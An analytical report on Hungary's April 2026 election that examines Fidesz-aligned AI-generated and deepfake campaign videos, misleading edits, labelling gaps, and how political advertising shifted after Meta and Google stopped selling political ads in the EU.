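# Hungary's 2026 Election as a Test of Europe's Defences Against AI-Driven Influence

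## The April 2026 vote and what "stress test" means

On 12 April 2026 Hungarians voted out Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, after sixteen years in government. The winning party, Tisza, had become a serious contender only two years earlier under Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. According to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), Tisza took 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats in the National Assembly. Fidesz and its junior partner, the Christian Democratic KDNP, took 38.6% and 52 seats. Turnout was a record 79.56%.

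The campaign also became known for its videos. Fidesz used generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request), and Krekó, Demény and colleagues judge in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that no other EU country had yet experienced its use to this degree. Several commentators called the vote a test, though they did not all mean a test of the same thing.

### Sixteen years of Fidesz government

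In 1989 Orbán, then a liberal, publicly demanded that Soviet troops leave Hungary, and during the 1990s he turned Fidesz from a liberal youth movement into a national-conservative party, as the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Hungary at a Crossroads* (2026) recounts. Fidesz and KDNP held a parliamentary majority continuously from 2010, and for most of that time they had the two thirds of seats needed to change the constitution.

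Hispán (2026) reports in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, written for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, that the two-thirds majorities amended the constitution, redrew the electoral system, and filled the top posts at the Constitutional Court, the prosecution service, the State Audit Office and the Media Council. Hispán calls the result an "electoral autocracy". In such a system, elections remain competitive and the government can lose, but the governing party has used its control of institutions, money, media and the rules to give itself advantages.

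The electoral rules are a good example, partly because they were expected to favour Fidesz but ended up rewarding its opponent, Tisza. Voters elect 106 members in single-member constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 93 from party lists, with a compensation mechanism that has repeatedly increased the biggest party's share of seats. Parliament redrew more than a third of the constituencies in 2024 and abolished the limit on campaign spending in 2025. *New Tricks and AI Tools in Hungary’s High-Stakes Election* (Szelényi, 2026), a Carnegie Europe commentary, cited preliminary modelling of the new map which suggested that an opposition party might need about 55% of the vote for a simple majority, while Fidesz could win two thirds of the seats with as little as 45%. Tisza then won more than two thirds of the seats with 53.2% of the vote. Whatever tilt the new boundaries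 had, the system still gave the leading party a large seat bonus.

The media were the other standing advantage. Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Szelényi put the share of traditional media with a pro-government bias at 80%. Hispán reports airtime figures for the news on M1, a public television channel, from the election observers of ODIHR, the human-rights and elections office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The government received around 43% of airtime and Fidesz another 22%, mostly neutral or positive in tone, while Tisza received around 29%, mostly negative. The commercial broadcasters RTL and ATV were more balanced, and Krekó and colleagues note that independent outlets, mostly online, had built a substantial audience despite years of pressure. Hungarian voters could therefore find other coverage, though many had to look for it.

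A false claim in Hungary could persist without a video, which matters for any judgement about AI. In September 2025 a pro-government outlet published a 600-page document as Tisza's official programme. Tisza denied it at once, and Szelényi reports credible signs that AI had written it. The government nonetheless held a "national consultation" on the supposed Tisza tax, posting questionnaires to every household. These would still have arrived if a platform had deleted every clip about the tax.

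### Magyar, the polls and the campaign

Magyar is a former diplomat and the ex-husband of Judit Varga, who was Orbán's justice minister. Her career collapsed in 2024 in a scandal over a presidential pardon. Magyar became widely known that February through an interview on the online channel Partizán, which Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary’s upcoming election* (2026) treats as the start of his rise. He later leaked recordings of Varga describing government interference in the justice system. Fidesz responded with a smear campaign that, unusually, did not work. After the European Parliament and local elections of 2024, Tisza was the main challenger, and by 2026 several older opposition parties had stood aside for it. Only five parties put up national lists, the fewest since 1990.

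In January 2026 Szelényi put Tisza's poll lead at ten to twelve points. In late March Politico Europe's poll tracker put it at nine to twelve, and some independent surveys put it as high as twenty among decided voters. One poll the BBC reported on 1 April gave Tisza 58% and Fidesz 35%. The final margin was 14.6 points.

Tisza, in other words, was well ahead before the official campaign opened and about as far ahead near its end. Anyone who wants to credit fact-checkers or Brussels with Fidesz's defeat has to start from that lead. (The steady lead does not show that the videos did nothing, either. Nobody knows what it would have been without them.)

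The official campaign began on 21 February, but ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) notes that the main contestants had been campaigning since mid-2025. Fidesz campaigned on war, Ukraine and the EU. At a mass rally on 15 March, Orbán told the crowd, "We have to choose who will form a government: me or Zelenskyy?" Tisza campaigned on corruption, public services and a change of regime. ODIHR concluded that voters had a genuine choice and candidates could campaign freely, but that the parties did not compete on equal terms because the ruling party used public office and public money throughout. Observers rated the voting positively in 99% of the polling stations they visited.

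### AI-generated, deepfaked or merely edited

Coverage of the campaign often runs together three things that need separate names.

A deepfake is one product of generative AI. It is realistic audio, image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. ODIHR describes two videos that illustrate the difference between deepfakes and other AI-generated content. Fidesz's official Facebook account posted one in which a young girl asks after her father, who is then executed, apparently in Ukraine. This AI-generated video was meant to frighten viewers, but it is not a deepfake because it impersonates no real person. Orbán's own account posted the other, in which Magyar takes a late-night call from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. It is a deepfake because it shows two real people in a conversation that never took place.

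Misleading editing is an older technique that needs no AI. Someone cuts genuine footage so that the speaker appears to mean something else. *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a pre-election brief from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, identifies manipulative video editing as the governing side's main technique. The brief draws on the work of the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz. Its finding makes it hard to describe 2026 as simply the AI election, and rules that apply only to synthetic media would not cover this kind of editing.

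None of these labels settles whether content deceives people. Both videos above carried a notice that AI had made them. A viewer who read it knew that the phone call was staged, but could still come away believing that Magyar takes orders from Brussels. Hispán says more generally that labels did not remove the manipulative effect of videos used as supposed evidence of the opposition's plans. Other AI content, such as an obvious cartoon or a generated backdrop, misleads nobody. Krekó and colleagues want regulators to treat this everyday use differently from deepfakes of opponents made to mislead voters. They suggest intent to deceive as the dividing line, while admitting that intent is hard to establish. That seems the right distinction, though a moderator with a queue of Hungarian-language videos has only the videos to judge intent by.

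Krekó and colleagues switch between "AI-generated videos" and "deepfake videos" when they report a single survey, so the respondents counted in their percentages may have had either in mind.

### Who called it a test

*Hungary Ahead of the 2026 Elections* (2026), published on 2 March by Eastblog, the University of Vienna's blog on eastern Europe, called the coming vote "a stress test for elections conducted under conditions of media capture". Written for Austrians, it argued that other countries have the same weaknesses as Hungary and should therefore watch which tactics the parties used, what regulators tried and whether the safeguards held.

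Other writers compared Hungary to a laboratory. In January Szelényi, a former member of the Hungarian parliament, described the government's methods as "a laboratory of electoral manipulation" that Europe should watch closely. After the vote Krekó and colleagues wrote that the election had "once again served as a laboratory for election manipulation". Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) contains much the same phrase, unsurprisingly, since Krekó and colleagues draw on the institute's research.

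The laboratory and the stress test are images for two different questions. In the laboratory, Fidesz is the experimenter, and the question is which techniques work well enough for other parties to copy. The stress test is about how well the defences work, meaning the platforms' rules, the fact-checkers, EU law and the national authorities. Fidesz's techniques could fail even if the defences barely functioned, simply because voters had tired of the message or cared more about hospitals. They could also succeed against fairly good defences. The election result is therefore only loose evidence of whether the techniques worked, and it provides very little evidence about the defences.

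Political Capital studied the AI videos, but it also reported content to platforms during the campaign, so it was one of the defenders whose work is in question. Its staff therefore have close knowledge of what happened and some stake in how that work is judged.

### The rehearsal kind of stress test

People who supervise online platforms use "stress test" in a more literal sense. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what platforms must do about illegal content and, for the largest platforms, about risks to elections. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national authority that supervises the law in that country. Hungary's is the media authority, NMHH. The European Board for Digital Services' *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators* (2025), written by the coordinators and the Commission, lists optional measures a coordinator can take around an election,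 including "tabletop exercises/stress tests".

A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal held shortly before the election. The coordinator brings together the relevant authorities, civil society groups and representatives of the large platforms, and gives them a scenario based on a past incident or an expected threat. For example, a fabricated recording of a candidate might appear two days before the vote. The participants work through who notices it, who contacts the platform and by what channel, who has the legal power to order anything, and who tells the public. The exercise is meant to find gaps while they are still easy to fix, such as a contact who has left the job or two agencies that each believe the other is responsible. Under the toolkit, it can last from two hours to a whole day.

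The same document describes a less demanding pre-election roundtable, where platforms explain the measures they have in place, and authorities and experts explain the national context and raise their concerns. A coordinator may include a tabletop exercise in a roundtable, but the exercise has to be participatory, so hearing a platform describe its escalation channel is not a substitute for trying to use it.

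NMHH held a roundtable in March, but there is no public sign that it or anyone else ran a tabletop exercise for the Hungarian election. State institutions told ODIHR that they had prepared a coordinated response in case online activity caused a crisis, which could conceivably have included a rehearsal. But ODIHR found that the main institutions with authority over online activity held no regular joint meetings during the election period and published nothing about their preparations. NMHH told the observers that it had identified no incident requiring a crisis response.

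A rehearsal might not have helped much. The toolkit is based on the assumption that state institutions are defending the election. In Hungary, the governing party was the most visible producer of the troubling content, and the president of NMHH is appointed on the prime minister's recommendation. A tabletop exercise in which the fabricated video came from the prime minister's own Facebook page would have been uncomfortable for the participants. So Hungary had a stress test only in the journalists' sense, in which an unrehearsed system came under real pressure with no agreed standard for passing.

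### Four questions in place of a pass mark

Fülöp and Teczár, two journalists at Lakmusz, warned a week after the vote against reading the result as a grade. The aim of work against disinformation, as Fülöp and Teczár (2026), in *Orbán’s Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick*, put it, is to give voters reliable information and the means to judge suspicious claims, and deciding who wins is no part of it. If that is right, a test of the defences has to ask about something other than seats:

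1. Was deceptive content stopped?
2. Was it stopped in time?
3. Were voters misled?
4. Was lawful speech left alone?

The first is harder than it looks, because a count of removals means little without some idea of how much there was to remove. The reason for a removal also matters. If a platform took down a deceptive video as a prohibited political advertisement, the same video could stay up as an ordinary post.

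Timing needs its own question because a correct decision on 13 April comes too late for someone who voted on the 12th. The campaign in Hungary also began early. The toolkit cites Commission guidelines under which the largest platforms should have election measures working at least one to six months before the electoral period, which began on 21 February. One month before that date is late January, and six months before is late August. The fake Tisza programme came out between the two, in September.

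Election results are a poor measure of whether voters were misled, because votes don't reliably show what people believe. Someone might believe that Tisza planned to bring back conscription and still vote for the party out of anger about corruption. Someone else might be fooled by none of the videos and vote Fidesz for the pension increase. Surveys measure belief better, provided they ask about particular claims and not just whether people remember feeling unsure.

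The last question is needed because a platform could do well on the first three and still cause harm. If it deleted every political video on the first complaint, it would quickly stop a great deal of deception, but it would also remove satire, opposition material and honest campaigning. This would favour the party with the most volunteers to file complaints, and Fidesz had spent a year recruiting online activists.

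## The AI-generated videos and who published them

Nobody knows how many AI-generated videos the campaign produced, so it is hard to say what share a platform or a regulator should have caught. The fullest catalogue is *Synthetic Influence* (2026) by Demény, Krekó and colleagues, which Political Capital dated 10 April, two days before the vote. It covers videos that reached many users or provoked a public argument, so it leaves out less successful ones, including those by various digital creators whose AI videos usually had moderate reach.

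| Date | Publisher | What the video shows | Plays or views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Oct 2025 | NEM | A cartoon attacking Tisza's alleged domestic plans | 28 million |
| 11 Oct 2025 | Viktor Orbán | Zelenskyy presents Tisza's mobile app and promises that the data is safe with him | 1.2 million |
| 13 Oct 2025 | Fidesz parliamentary group | Magyar smashes a cardboard Orbán on stage | 239,000 |
| 17 Oct 2025 | NEM | Magyar mutters in a straitjacket in a psychiatric cell | 7.4 million |
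| 28 Oct 2025 | Balázs Orbán | Magyar appears to announce pension cuts | 500,000 |
| 31 Oct 2025 | NEM | Magyar and a Tisza colleague drag a young man off to the army | 10 million |
| 6 Nov 2025 | NEM | Zelenskyy tracks the app's users in real time | 10 million |
| 28 Nov 2025 | NEM | Von der Leyen orders Magyar to drive towards war, Brussels and higher taxes | 9.2 million |
| Dec 2025 | NEM | A "Tisza Santa Claus" brings every generation of a family a harmful gift | 17 million |
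| 4 Feb 2026 | Viktor Orbán, then NEM | Von der Leyen telephones Magyar with instructions | 1.8 million and 3.7 million |
| 4–7 Feb 2026 | Ellenszél (opposition) | Hungarians abroad say they will vote for Orbán or Fidesz (six videos) | 141,000–330,000 each |
| 18 and 19 Feb 2026 | Fidesz Budapest, then Fidesz | A captured Hungarian soldier dies while his daughter waits at home | 700,000 and 818,000 |

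All of these went up on Facebook, and the counts in the last two rows date from 10 March.

Seven of the videos came from the National Resistance Movement (NEM), a campaign group that backs Fidesz, and had about 85 million plays in total. The six posted by Viktor Orbán, his political director Balázs Orbán (no relation) and Fidesz's pages had a little over 5 million. Much of the gap exists because NEM paid to promote all of its AI videos, even after Facebook banned political advertising. NEM is formally separate from Fidesz, but one of its founders, Gábor Szűcs, stood on the party's national list, as EDMO's brief notes. By October 2025 NEM belonged to the owner of Megafon, an organisation that promotes pro-government influencers, according to Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up*.

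### Plays are not people

Hungary has about 8.1 million registered voters, so the cartoon's 28 million plays come to roughly three and a half per voter, but this average doesn't show how many voters watched it. In the Hungarian version of the catalogue, *AI-alapú manipuláció* (2026), Demény, Krekó and colleagues give most of the counts as the number of times a video started. Facebook starts many videos automatically as a user scrolls, and one person can add several plays by letting a short clip loop or seeing it again the next evening. Some viewers are also too young to vote.

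The Santa Claus video was played 17 million times, more than twice the number of eligible voters, but far fewer than 17 million people saw it. Its ads reached at least 1.9 million separate users, according to Meta's Ad Library, the company's public database of advertisements. The total audience was larger, because some people came across the video without an ad. For that reason, and because 1.9 million is a minimum, dividing plays by users reached would not give the average number of plays per viewer.

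Adding up the reach of separate ads can also overstate the audience, because the same person may have seen several. NEM ran twelve versions of its ad about Zelenskyy tracking app users, each of which reached between 400,000 and 640,000 people. The published figures are consistent with a combined audience of anywhere from about 640,000, if the same people saw all twelve, to several million, if nobody saw more than one.

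The same caution applies to much smaller publishers. Lakmusz's *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads* (2026) covers an anonymous page called Not our war, whose videos had been played 793,500 times by 20 February. Its ads had a total reach of nearly half a million, but that figure appears to add together the reach of thirteen videos, so a user who saw three of them would be counted three times.

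In July 2026 Political Capital concluded that the fictional AI videos and proxy pages fell far short of replacing the reach Fidesz had through political ads before the platforms stopped accepting them.

### Fiction meant to frighten

The best-known AI video of the campaign is Fidesz's 33-second film of the girl and her executed father, who kneels blindfolded on a rain-soaked battlefield in Hungarian uniform. Komuves, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the agency had confirmed the use of Google's AI models. (Lakmusz and EDMO both place the video in January. That must be a slip, since Magyar's protest against it and the Reuters report are from 19 February.)

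Demény and colleagues reconstruct the argument behind the film and the text posted with it. The argument is that Magyar has made a deal with Manfred Weber, who leads the centre-right group in the European Parliament, that Brussels is preparing to send soldiers to the war, and that Magyar cannot refuse the EU. The conclusion is that a Tisza government would send Hungarians to Ukraine to die, and that only Fidesz will prevent it. The images show only the dying. Only the words connect the dead soldier to Tisza, which had said that it would send neither troops nor weapons.

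Magyar called the video "soulless manipulation", but Fidesz defended it. Gergely Gulyás, Orbán's chief of staff, said that the war killed or seriously injured more than a thousand people every day. "What we see is the reality of the war," he told reporters. Tamás Menczer, the communications director of the Fidesz–KDNP alliance, was asked about the video in an interview that Kansara and Pálfi quote in their BBC article *AI videos fuel rhetoric as Orbán bids for four more years*. He answered that Hungarians could die if Tisza won, because Tisza supported the war, but he did not comment on the use of AI.

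The government had taken a similar line the summer before. An administrator of the Warriors' Club, a Facebook group that Orbán founded, posted an AI-generated video in which Ukrainian soldiers drag a man away from his family and beat him to death. The government's information centre told Telex, "We are glad that this video was made" (*Fidesz and AI*, 2025). The centre said the video commemorated József Sebestyén, a Hungarian who, it said, had died during forced conscription in Ukraine.

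Gulyás has a point, but he was answering a charge that nobody had made. Parties have long hired actors for election films, and filming a staged execution would be no more honest than generating one with AI. People do die in Ukraine in the way the video shows. The dispute, however, was over whether a vote for Tisza would send Hungarian soldiers to fight there, and the number of casualties in Ukraine is irrelevant to that.

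The telephone video is also fictional. It is styled as a thriller, with rain and lightning, and shows von der Leyen telling Magyar in Hungarian, over a red landline, to send money to Ukraine. It was part of a wider campaign, online and on the streets, with the slogan "He cannot say no to them." Orbán posted it on 4 February, warning that the scene could come true, and NEM posted it a few hours later. The European Commission urged him to avoid deception, according to OECD's *Hungarian PM Posts AI-Generated Deepfake Video, Prompting EU Warning* (2026). The video had more than 1.5 million views by then.

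Some of the openly fictional videos used ridicule rather than fear. The straitjacket video ridiculed Magyar in a way that Demény and colleagues call dehumanising, and it supported a claim that he was mentally unfit for office. An earlier NEM clip showed him floating down the river Tisza in a bathtub, whistling.

The page Not our war published its first war story on 3 January, more than six weeks before Fidesz released its own. In one video, a groom puts on his wedding ring, then appears at the front line, where he sets off a hand grenade and dies. In another, a boy leaves school, joins the army and dies in a drone attack, and the white roses from his graduation reappear on his grave. These videos mention no party. Lakmusz found no official tie to Fidesz, but the president of Fidelitas, the party's youth organisation, followed the page, and Fidelitas was already using "Not our war" as the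 slogan of a petition. One of the page's later videos ended with the same two sentences as Fidesz's film: "War takes everything away. Let's not take any risks!"

Krekó and colleagues attribute the heavy use of AI content to its emotional force, how easily it spreads and how it turns a political message into a simple picture. They also think Fidesz needed a substitute for the advertising it had lost. The lost advertising can only be part of the explanation, because the Sebestyén video and NEM's first AI clips came out before Meta stopped taking political ads in October 2025.

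### Things Magyar never said

On 28 October 2025 Balázs Orbán posted a 38-second AI-generated video in which Magyar, standing at a lectern, appears to say that the pension system is too generous and that some pensions should be taxed. Magyar had not said this. The statements came from other people, who according to Demény and colleagues had at most a loose connection to Tisza. Nothing in the scene was obviously unreal, and the post did not disclose that AI had made the video.

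The next day Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint for defamation, as Komuves reported in *Hungary’s opposition leader to file criminal complaint over alleged deepfake video* (2025). Balázs Orbán replied on Facebook that Magyar wanted to "silence those who uncover their real intentions." Gábor Polyák, a media scholar at Eötvös Loránd University, told Komuves that Hungarian civil and criminal law protected people against defamatory fake videos but that the courts had yet to rule on such a case. Magyar filed the complaint, but no outcome seems to be public.

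Balázs Orbán's reply makes sense only if the words expressed Tisza's policy, no matter who said them. A court later found the claims about Tisza's pension and tax plans false. Even if the claims had been true, the honest way to make the point would have been to show the people who actually said the words. They were fairly clearly left out because few voters would have cared what they thought.

The altered rally video was a little more deceptive because it was based on something that had happened. Magyar did take a life-sized cardboard Orbán on stage at some rallies, but the video added an AI-generated sequence in which he smashes it near the edge of the stage. Balázs Németh, the spokesman of Fidesz's parliamentary group, played the video on his daily interview programme after telling viewers that AI had generated it. The parliamentary group then posted an excerpt without that introduction.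 According to Telex, the editing made Németh and his guest appear to be discussing a genuine recording. A few months earlier, Németh had publicly complained about fake AI videos flooding the internet.

Pro-government media also published AI-generated still images. In March, Hungarian police stopped a convoy carrying cash and gold to Ukraine for a Ukrainian state bank. According to EDMO's brief, the outlet Ripost illustrated the story with an AI-generated photograph that exaggerated the amount of money and made the bank's employees look like gangsters. Kansara and Pálfi compared images that one outlet had presented as fact with the government's own footage and found that neither the police uniforms nor the Ukrainians' clothes matched.

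The two realistic videos of Magyar in the catalogue have the fewest plays of any on the government side, 500,000 and 239,000. Nearly all the videos with ten million plays or more are ones that few adults could mistake for real footage. According to EDMO's brief, most of the governing side's AI content was easy to recognise, so its capacity to deceive was fairly low. Lakmusz did not fact-check the obvious fiction for that reason. This is limited reassurance, because the conscription video was also easy to recognise as AI, yet it contained a deception that had nothing to do with AI.

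### The conscription quotation

Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi is a former chief of Hungary's general staff who became Tisza's defence expert. He said on camera that Hungary's situation "is not such that, in optimal circumstances, we should reintroduce mandatory military service." The wording is clumsy, but it is clear enough that he saw no need for conscription.

Fidelitas cut off the first half, leaving real footage of Ruszin-Szendi saying that Hungary should bring conscription back. It put the clip on the website of a petition against compulsory service, which it launched on 13 October 2025. No AI was involved up to this point.

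On 31 October NEM released the video in which Magyar and Ruszin-Szendi break into a young couple's home and take the man away to be a soldier. The break-in scene was AI-generated. NEM inserted the shortened clip of the real Ruszin-Szendi into it, so viewers saw what looked like his stated policy together with its consequences. The government later printed the same false quotation in a pamphlet it sent to pensioners.

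The clip is a dull few seconds of a man talking about defence policy, but it looks like evidence. Pairing it with the AI scene gives a source to a vivid, frightening picture that nobody would accept as evidence on its own.

A "Made with AI" label would do little against this. Viewers would know not to take the break-in literally, but the quotation is genuine footage. A careful viewer who read the label might well discount the invented scene and trust the quotation because it is real, even though the quotation is the deceptive part. Software that detects synthetic video would also correctly pass the quotation as genuine. To find the deception, someone has to go back to the original recording and listen to the whole sentence.

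Orbán also used the method. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán targets Ukraine’s EU bid with shocking AI video featuring Hungarian coffins* describes a video on his Facebook page that opens with Ruszin-Szendi apparently saying it would be right for Hungarian forces to go to Ukraine if it belonged to the EU or NATO. The clip came from a six-month-old interview and stops before he finishes his thought.

With István Kapitány, another Tisza politician, the order was reversed. Kapitány had talked about creating a culture, if Tisza won, in which leaders announce their goals and then achieve them. According to Lakmusz's *Fearmongering with AI-generated videos, manipulated speeches and Péter Magyar’s Trump moment*, pro-government voices cut the statement in half so that he seemed to say Tisza would reveal its goals only after winning. Then Balázs Hidvéghi, a Fidesz politician, made an AI video of Kapitány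 saying the invented sentence. The video had an inconspicuous AI label, but the label did not indicate that the quote was also false.

### Were the videos labelled?

Sources disagree about whether the videos were labelled as AI-generated. An October 2025 report in Columbia Gorge News calls NEM's AI videos "mostly unlabelled". EDMO's brief describes both the execution video and the telephone video as unlabelled, while ODIHR's observers recorded AI notices on both. Komuves and Global Voices say Fidesz labelled some videos but not others. Most of the contradiction arises because the sources refer to copies from different publishers.

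Kansara and Pálfi found that Orbán's post of the telephone video disclosed the use of AI and NEM's did not. EDMO's brief introduces it as a NEM video, and it is right about NEM's copy. NEM's copy had twice as many views as Orbán's, so most views of the video came without the disclosure.

It is less clear whether the execution video was labelled as AI-generated. Kansara and Pálfi quote Fidesz as writing, "The video is an AI video, but the war is really horrible." In the same text, Fidesz complains that Magyar does not want people to see the film, so it probably wrote the text after he had protested. The caption that Komuves quoted from the Budapest branch's post calls the scene "only a nightmare now", which suggests fiction but does not mention AI. Komuves also wrote that Gulyás "did not deny" the use of AI, which would be an odd phrase if the post had already disclosed it. Most likely, the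 Budapest branch published the film without a clear notice and the national party's version had one. EDMO's brief refers to the Budapest post and ODIHR to the national account, so both can be correct.

The labelling record is worse for the realistic videos. The pension video had no label, and neither did the parliamentary group's version of the cardboard video. When Telex asked Balázs Orbán's office about another realistic clip, in which a Tisza activist sends passers-by to the Fidesz stand, the office produced a screenshot to show that it had marked the video as AI. The video did have a small tag, but it appeared only in Facebook's mobile app and not in web browsers. Users did see a standard Facebook note that the audio was "original", which means only that it was not taken from another video. A clip on Gulyás's page that showed Magyar raging at a computer was labelled more clearly, with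 the words "AI-generated video" burned into the frames.

Putting the AI label in the video image itself helps because a notice in the text of a post can be lost when someone else copies the video. In September 2025, public television news showed part of the NEM bathtub video, in which a fictitious reporter and interviewee discuss Tisza's supposed tax increase. The broadcaster did not indicate that AI had generated it.

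Facebook can also add a label itself, and one case suggests when Meta thinks that necessary. On 4 November 2025 a political Facebook page posted an eight-second video, apparently AI-generated, of Magyar fuming about automated campaign calls. It had over 100,000 views, and 209 users reported it. Meta left it up after an automated decision. One of those users appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions and described the case in *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026). Meta told the Board that the video would not have merited an AI label, partly because it seemed to be a joke and partly because it appeared "well in advance of a critical event", meaning the April election. The Board dropped the case in May 2026 without ruling because the user who posted the video had deleted it.

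Calling it a joke is reasonable, since nearly half of the roughly 3,000 reactions were laughing ones. Meta's point about timing is much less convincing. Balázs Orbán had posted the pension video only a week earlier, and by Meta's reasoning that was also well before the election, even though the parties had been campaigning since the summer.

### The opposition's videos

Like Fidesz and its allies, Ellenszél, a news outlet linked to the Democratic Coalition, published AI videos, posting six highly realistic ones on Facebook between 4 and 7 February. The Democratic Coalition, an older opposition party that competed separately from Tisza, wanted to take the vote away from Hungarian citizens living abroad, and said so on billboards. In each video, someone asks Hungarians abroad whether they will vote in the election. They say yes, for Orbán or for Fidesz, and the conversation ends in mocking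 laughter.

These people do not exist, and viewers had little way of knowing it. The videos misrepresent a real group of voters as sneering at the country whose government they help to choose, although the videos are not deepfakes. NEM also invented citizens to express outrage at Magyar's supposed plans. The Ellenszél videos are arguably more deceptive than the cartoon or the telephone call.

The difference is in quantity. Even if all six had matched the most popular among them, together they would have had just under 2 million plays, about half as many as NEM's least-watched video in the catalogue. EDMO's brief reports no opposition use of AI on the governing side's scale, and Demény and colleagues name the Democratic Coalition as the only significant opposition user.

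Tisza, Fidesz's main challenger, mostly did not use AI, but it did make misleading claims. Magyar alleged that Fidesz itself wanted to bring back conscription. Kansara and Pálfi found nothing to support this beyond brief remarks by two Fidesz politicians in 2016, and Lakmusz thinks he was probably relying on something Orbán had said 25 years earlier, before Hungary abolished the draft. Hungarian Conservative, a partisan source, also alleges in *Opposition Leader Magyar Caught Using Manipulated Video to Smear Orbán over Ukraine* that Magyar shared a doctored video of Orbán in 2025, two days after promising that a Tisza government would make such falsifications a crime.

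## How paid videos spread despite the platforms' ban on political ads

In October 2025, NEM paid Facebook to show its cartoon about Tisza to more people, just after Facebook had stopped accepting political ads anywhere in the EU. Google had stopped two weeks earlier. Both companies stopped because they did not want to sell political ads under new EU rules. EU law allows such ads, though news reports sometimes describe the change as an EU ban.

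### Why Google and Meta left the market

The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising (TTPA) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Its main duties for platforms are to label political ads, archive them, and provide information on spending and targeting (Carolan, 2026, *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*). The regulation also restricts how advertisers may target people and provides for a public EU repository of online political ads, which did not yet exist when Hungary voted.

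Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop running political ads in the EU, and did so on 22 September 2025. Meta announced the same decision in July 2025 and stopped on 6 October. TikTok had refused paid political ads worldwide since 2019. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) cites "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. The company says it could either rebuild its advertising product, with no guarantee that regulators would accept the result, or drop political ads altogether.

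Labels and archives can't have been the main obstacle. By its own account, Meta had checked the identity of political advertisers, shown who paid for their ads and kept a public library of the ads since 2018. Its stated objection is to the limits on targeting, which it calls a threat to "the principles of personalized advertising". Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) partly supports this objection, arguing that a law confined to transparency and advertiser verification would probably have kept the platforms in the market. Dachwitz (2026), in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, is unsympathetic and considers the companies' decision to ban the ads instead of following the rules a calculated one.

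Meta's ban is also wider than the law. It covers ads on "social issues" such as health, crime, immigration and the environment, so it can block a charity's information campaign as well as a party's attack ad. It does not cover ordinary posts, so a Hungarian politician could still post any video that Facebook's other rules allowed, but could not pay Facebook to promote it.

### What the ban removed

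Fidesz had the most to lose from the ban in Hungary. In the first nine months of 2025, the party and its affiliates, including government agencies and friendly media, spent €9.2 million on political ads on Google and Meta, 87% of all such spending in the country, according to Political Capital. An analyst told DW that October that Fidesz was losing "a very important pillar of its communication strategy."

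EDMO's pre-election brief reports a clear decrease in political advertising compared with earlier elections, and *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025) reported in December that most ads had disappeared. Nobody can reliably measure the decrease, because the companies withdrew the data along with the ads. Political Capital's *The government dominated social media advertising in Hungary again in 2025* notes that Google has disclosed no spending data fit for analysis since 22 September and Meta none since 27 September. Meta now shows spending only for ads it has recognised as political, so the public cannot see how much was spent on the political ads it missed.

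The fullest record of what followed the ban is Liberties' *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2025), a monitoring brief for the European Commission, together with its sequels from March and April 2026. Liberties, a Berlin-based civil liberties group, drew mainly on Hungarian researchers and journalists. It concluded that the ban had not reduced attempts to influence voters online, and that the attempts had moved to channels where outsiders could see less.

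Recruitment was one of these channels. Fidesz had built two networks of online supporters, the Digital Civic Circles and Orbán's Warriors' Club, which had nearly 60,000 members. After the ban took effect, they placed over 4,000 ads on Meta inviting people to sign up or take part, according to EDMO's summary of *The Houdini Ads*. The ads for the Circles looked like community-building but led to forms that collected personal data.

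Influencers were another way around the ban. When Orbán went to a European Council meeting in December 2025, pro-government influencers travelled with him and posted constantly from the summit. Ad archives don't include such posts because nobody pays the platform to show them, even if someone has paid for the influencer's travel. Journalists at Telex also found about 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles whose likes boosted Fidesz politicians' posts. Before the ban, someone had offered the owners of about 50 Instagram meme accounts up to 4 million forints (about €10,000) each for their pages. Several owners suspected that the buyer wanted to turn the accounts into political channels.

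None of this seems to have worked as well as buying ads. Political Capital found that the two supporter networks extended the reach of Fidesz's posts only modestly, while posts by Tisza's candidates drew twice as many reactions as those of their Fidesz rivals despite having fewer followers. Liberties is probably right that Fidesz tried as hard as before, but the ban took away most of an advantage it had gained through spending. The ban is one of the few things outside the campaign that plainly made Fidesz's work harder. However, it was a side effect of two companies' dislike of a regulation, so it is odd to count it among Europe's defences.

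### Ads that passed as something else

The ban depended on Meta recognising political ads, which it often failed to do even when the advertiser was standing for parliament.

Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) reports a count by Political Capital, which found that 14 of Fidesz's 106 constituency candidates placed 181 ads from 1 to 25 January. Meta classified 19 of them as political. Balázs Németh, the spokesman who had shown the altered rally video on his programme, placed 37. Lakmusz found no noticeable difference between the ads Meta removed and those it allowed. For example, Zita Kelei advertised a poll that predicted a Fidesz victory, and Meta removed the ad. Six days later she advertised a similar post about another survey, and it ran. Lakmusz also found that the Tisza candidates standing against the four Fidesz candidates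 with the most ads had placed none.

The figure of 162 successful ads probably shrank later, because any such count depends on the day it is made. In Political Capital's second count, 20 Fidesz pages ran 456 ads between 1 January and 11 February. Meta had classified 31% of these as political by 13 February and 71% three days later. The later classification made no difference to voters, who had already seen the ads.

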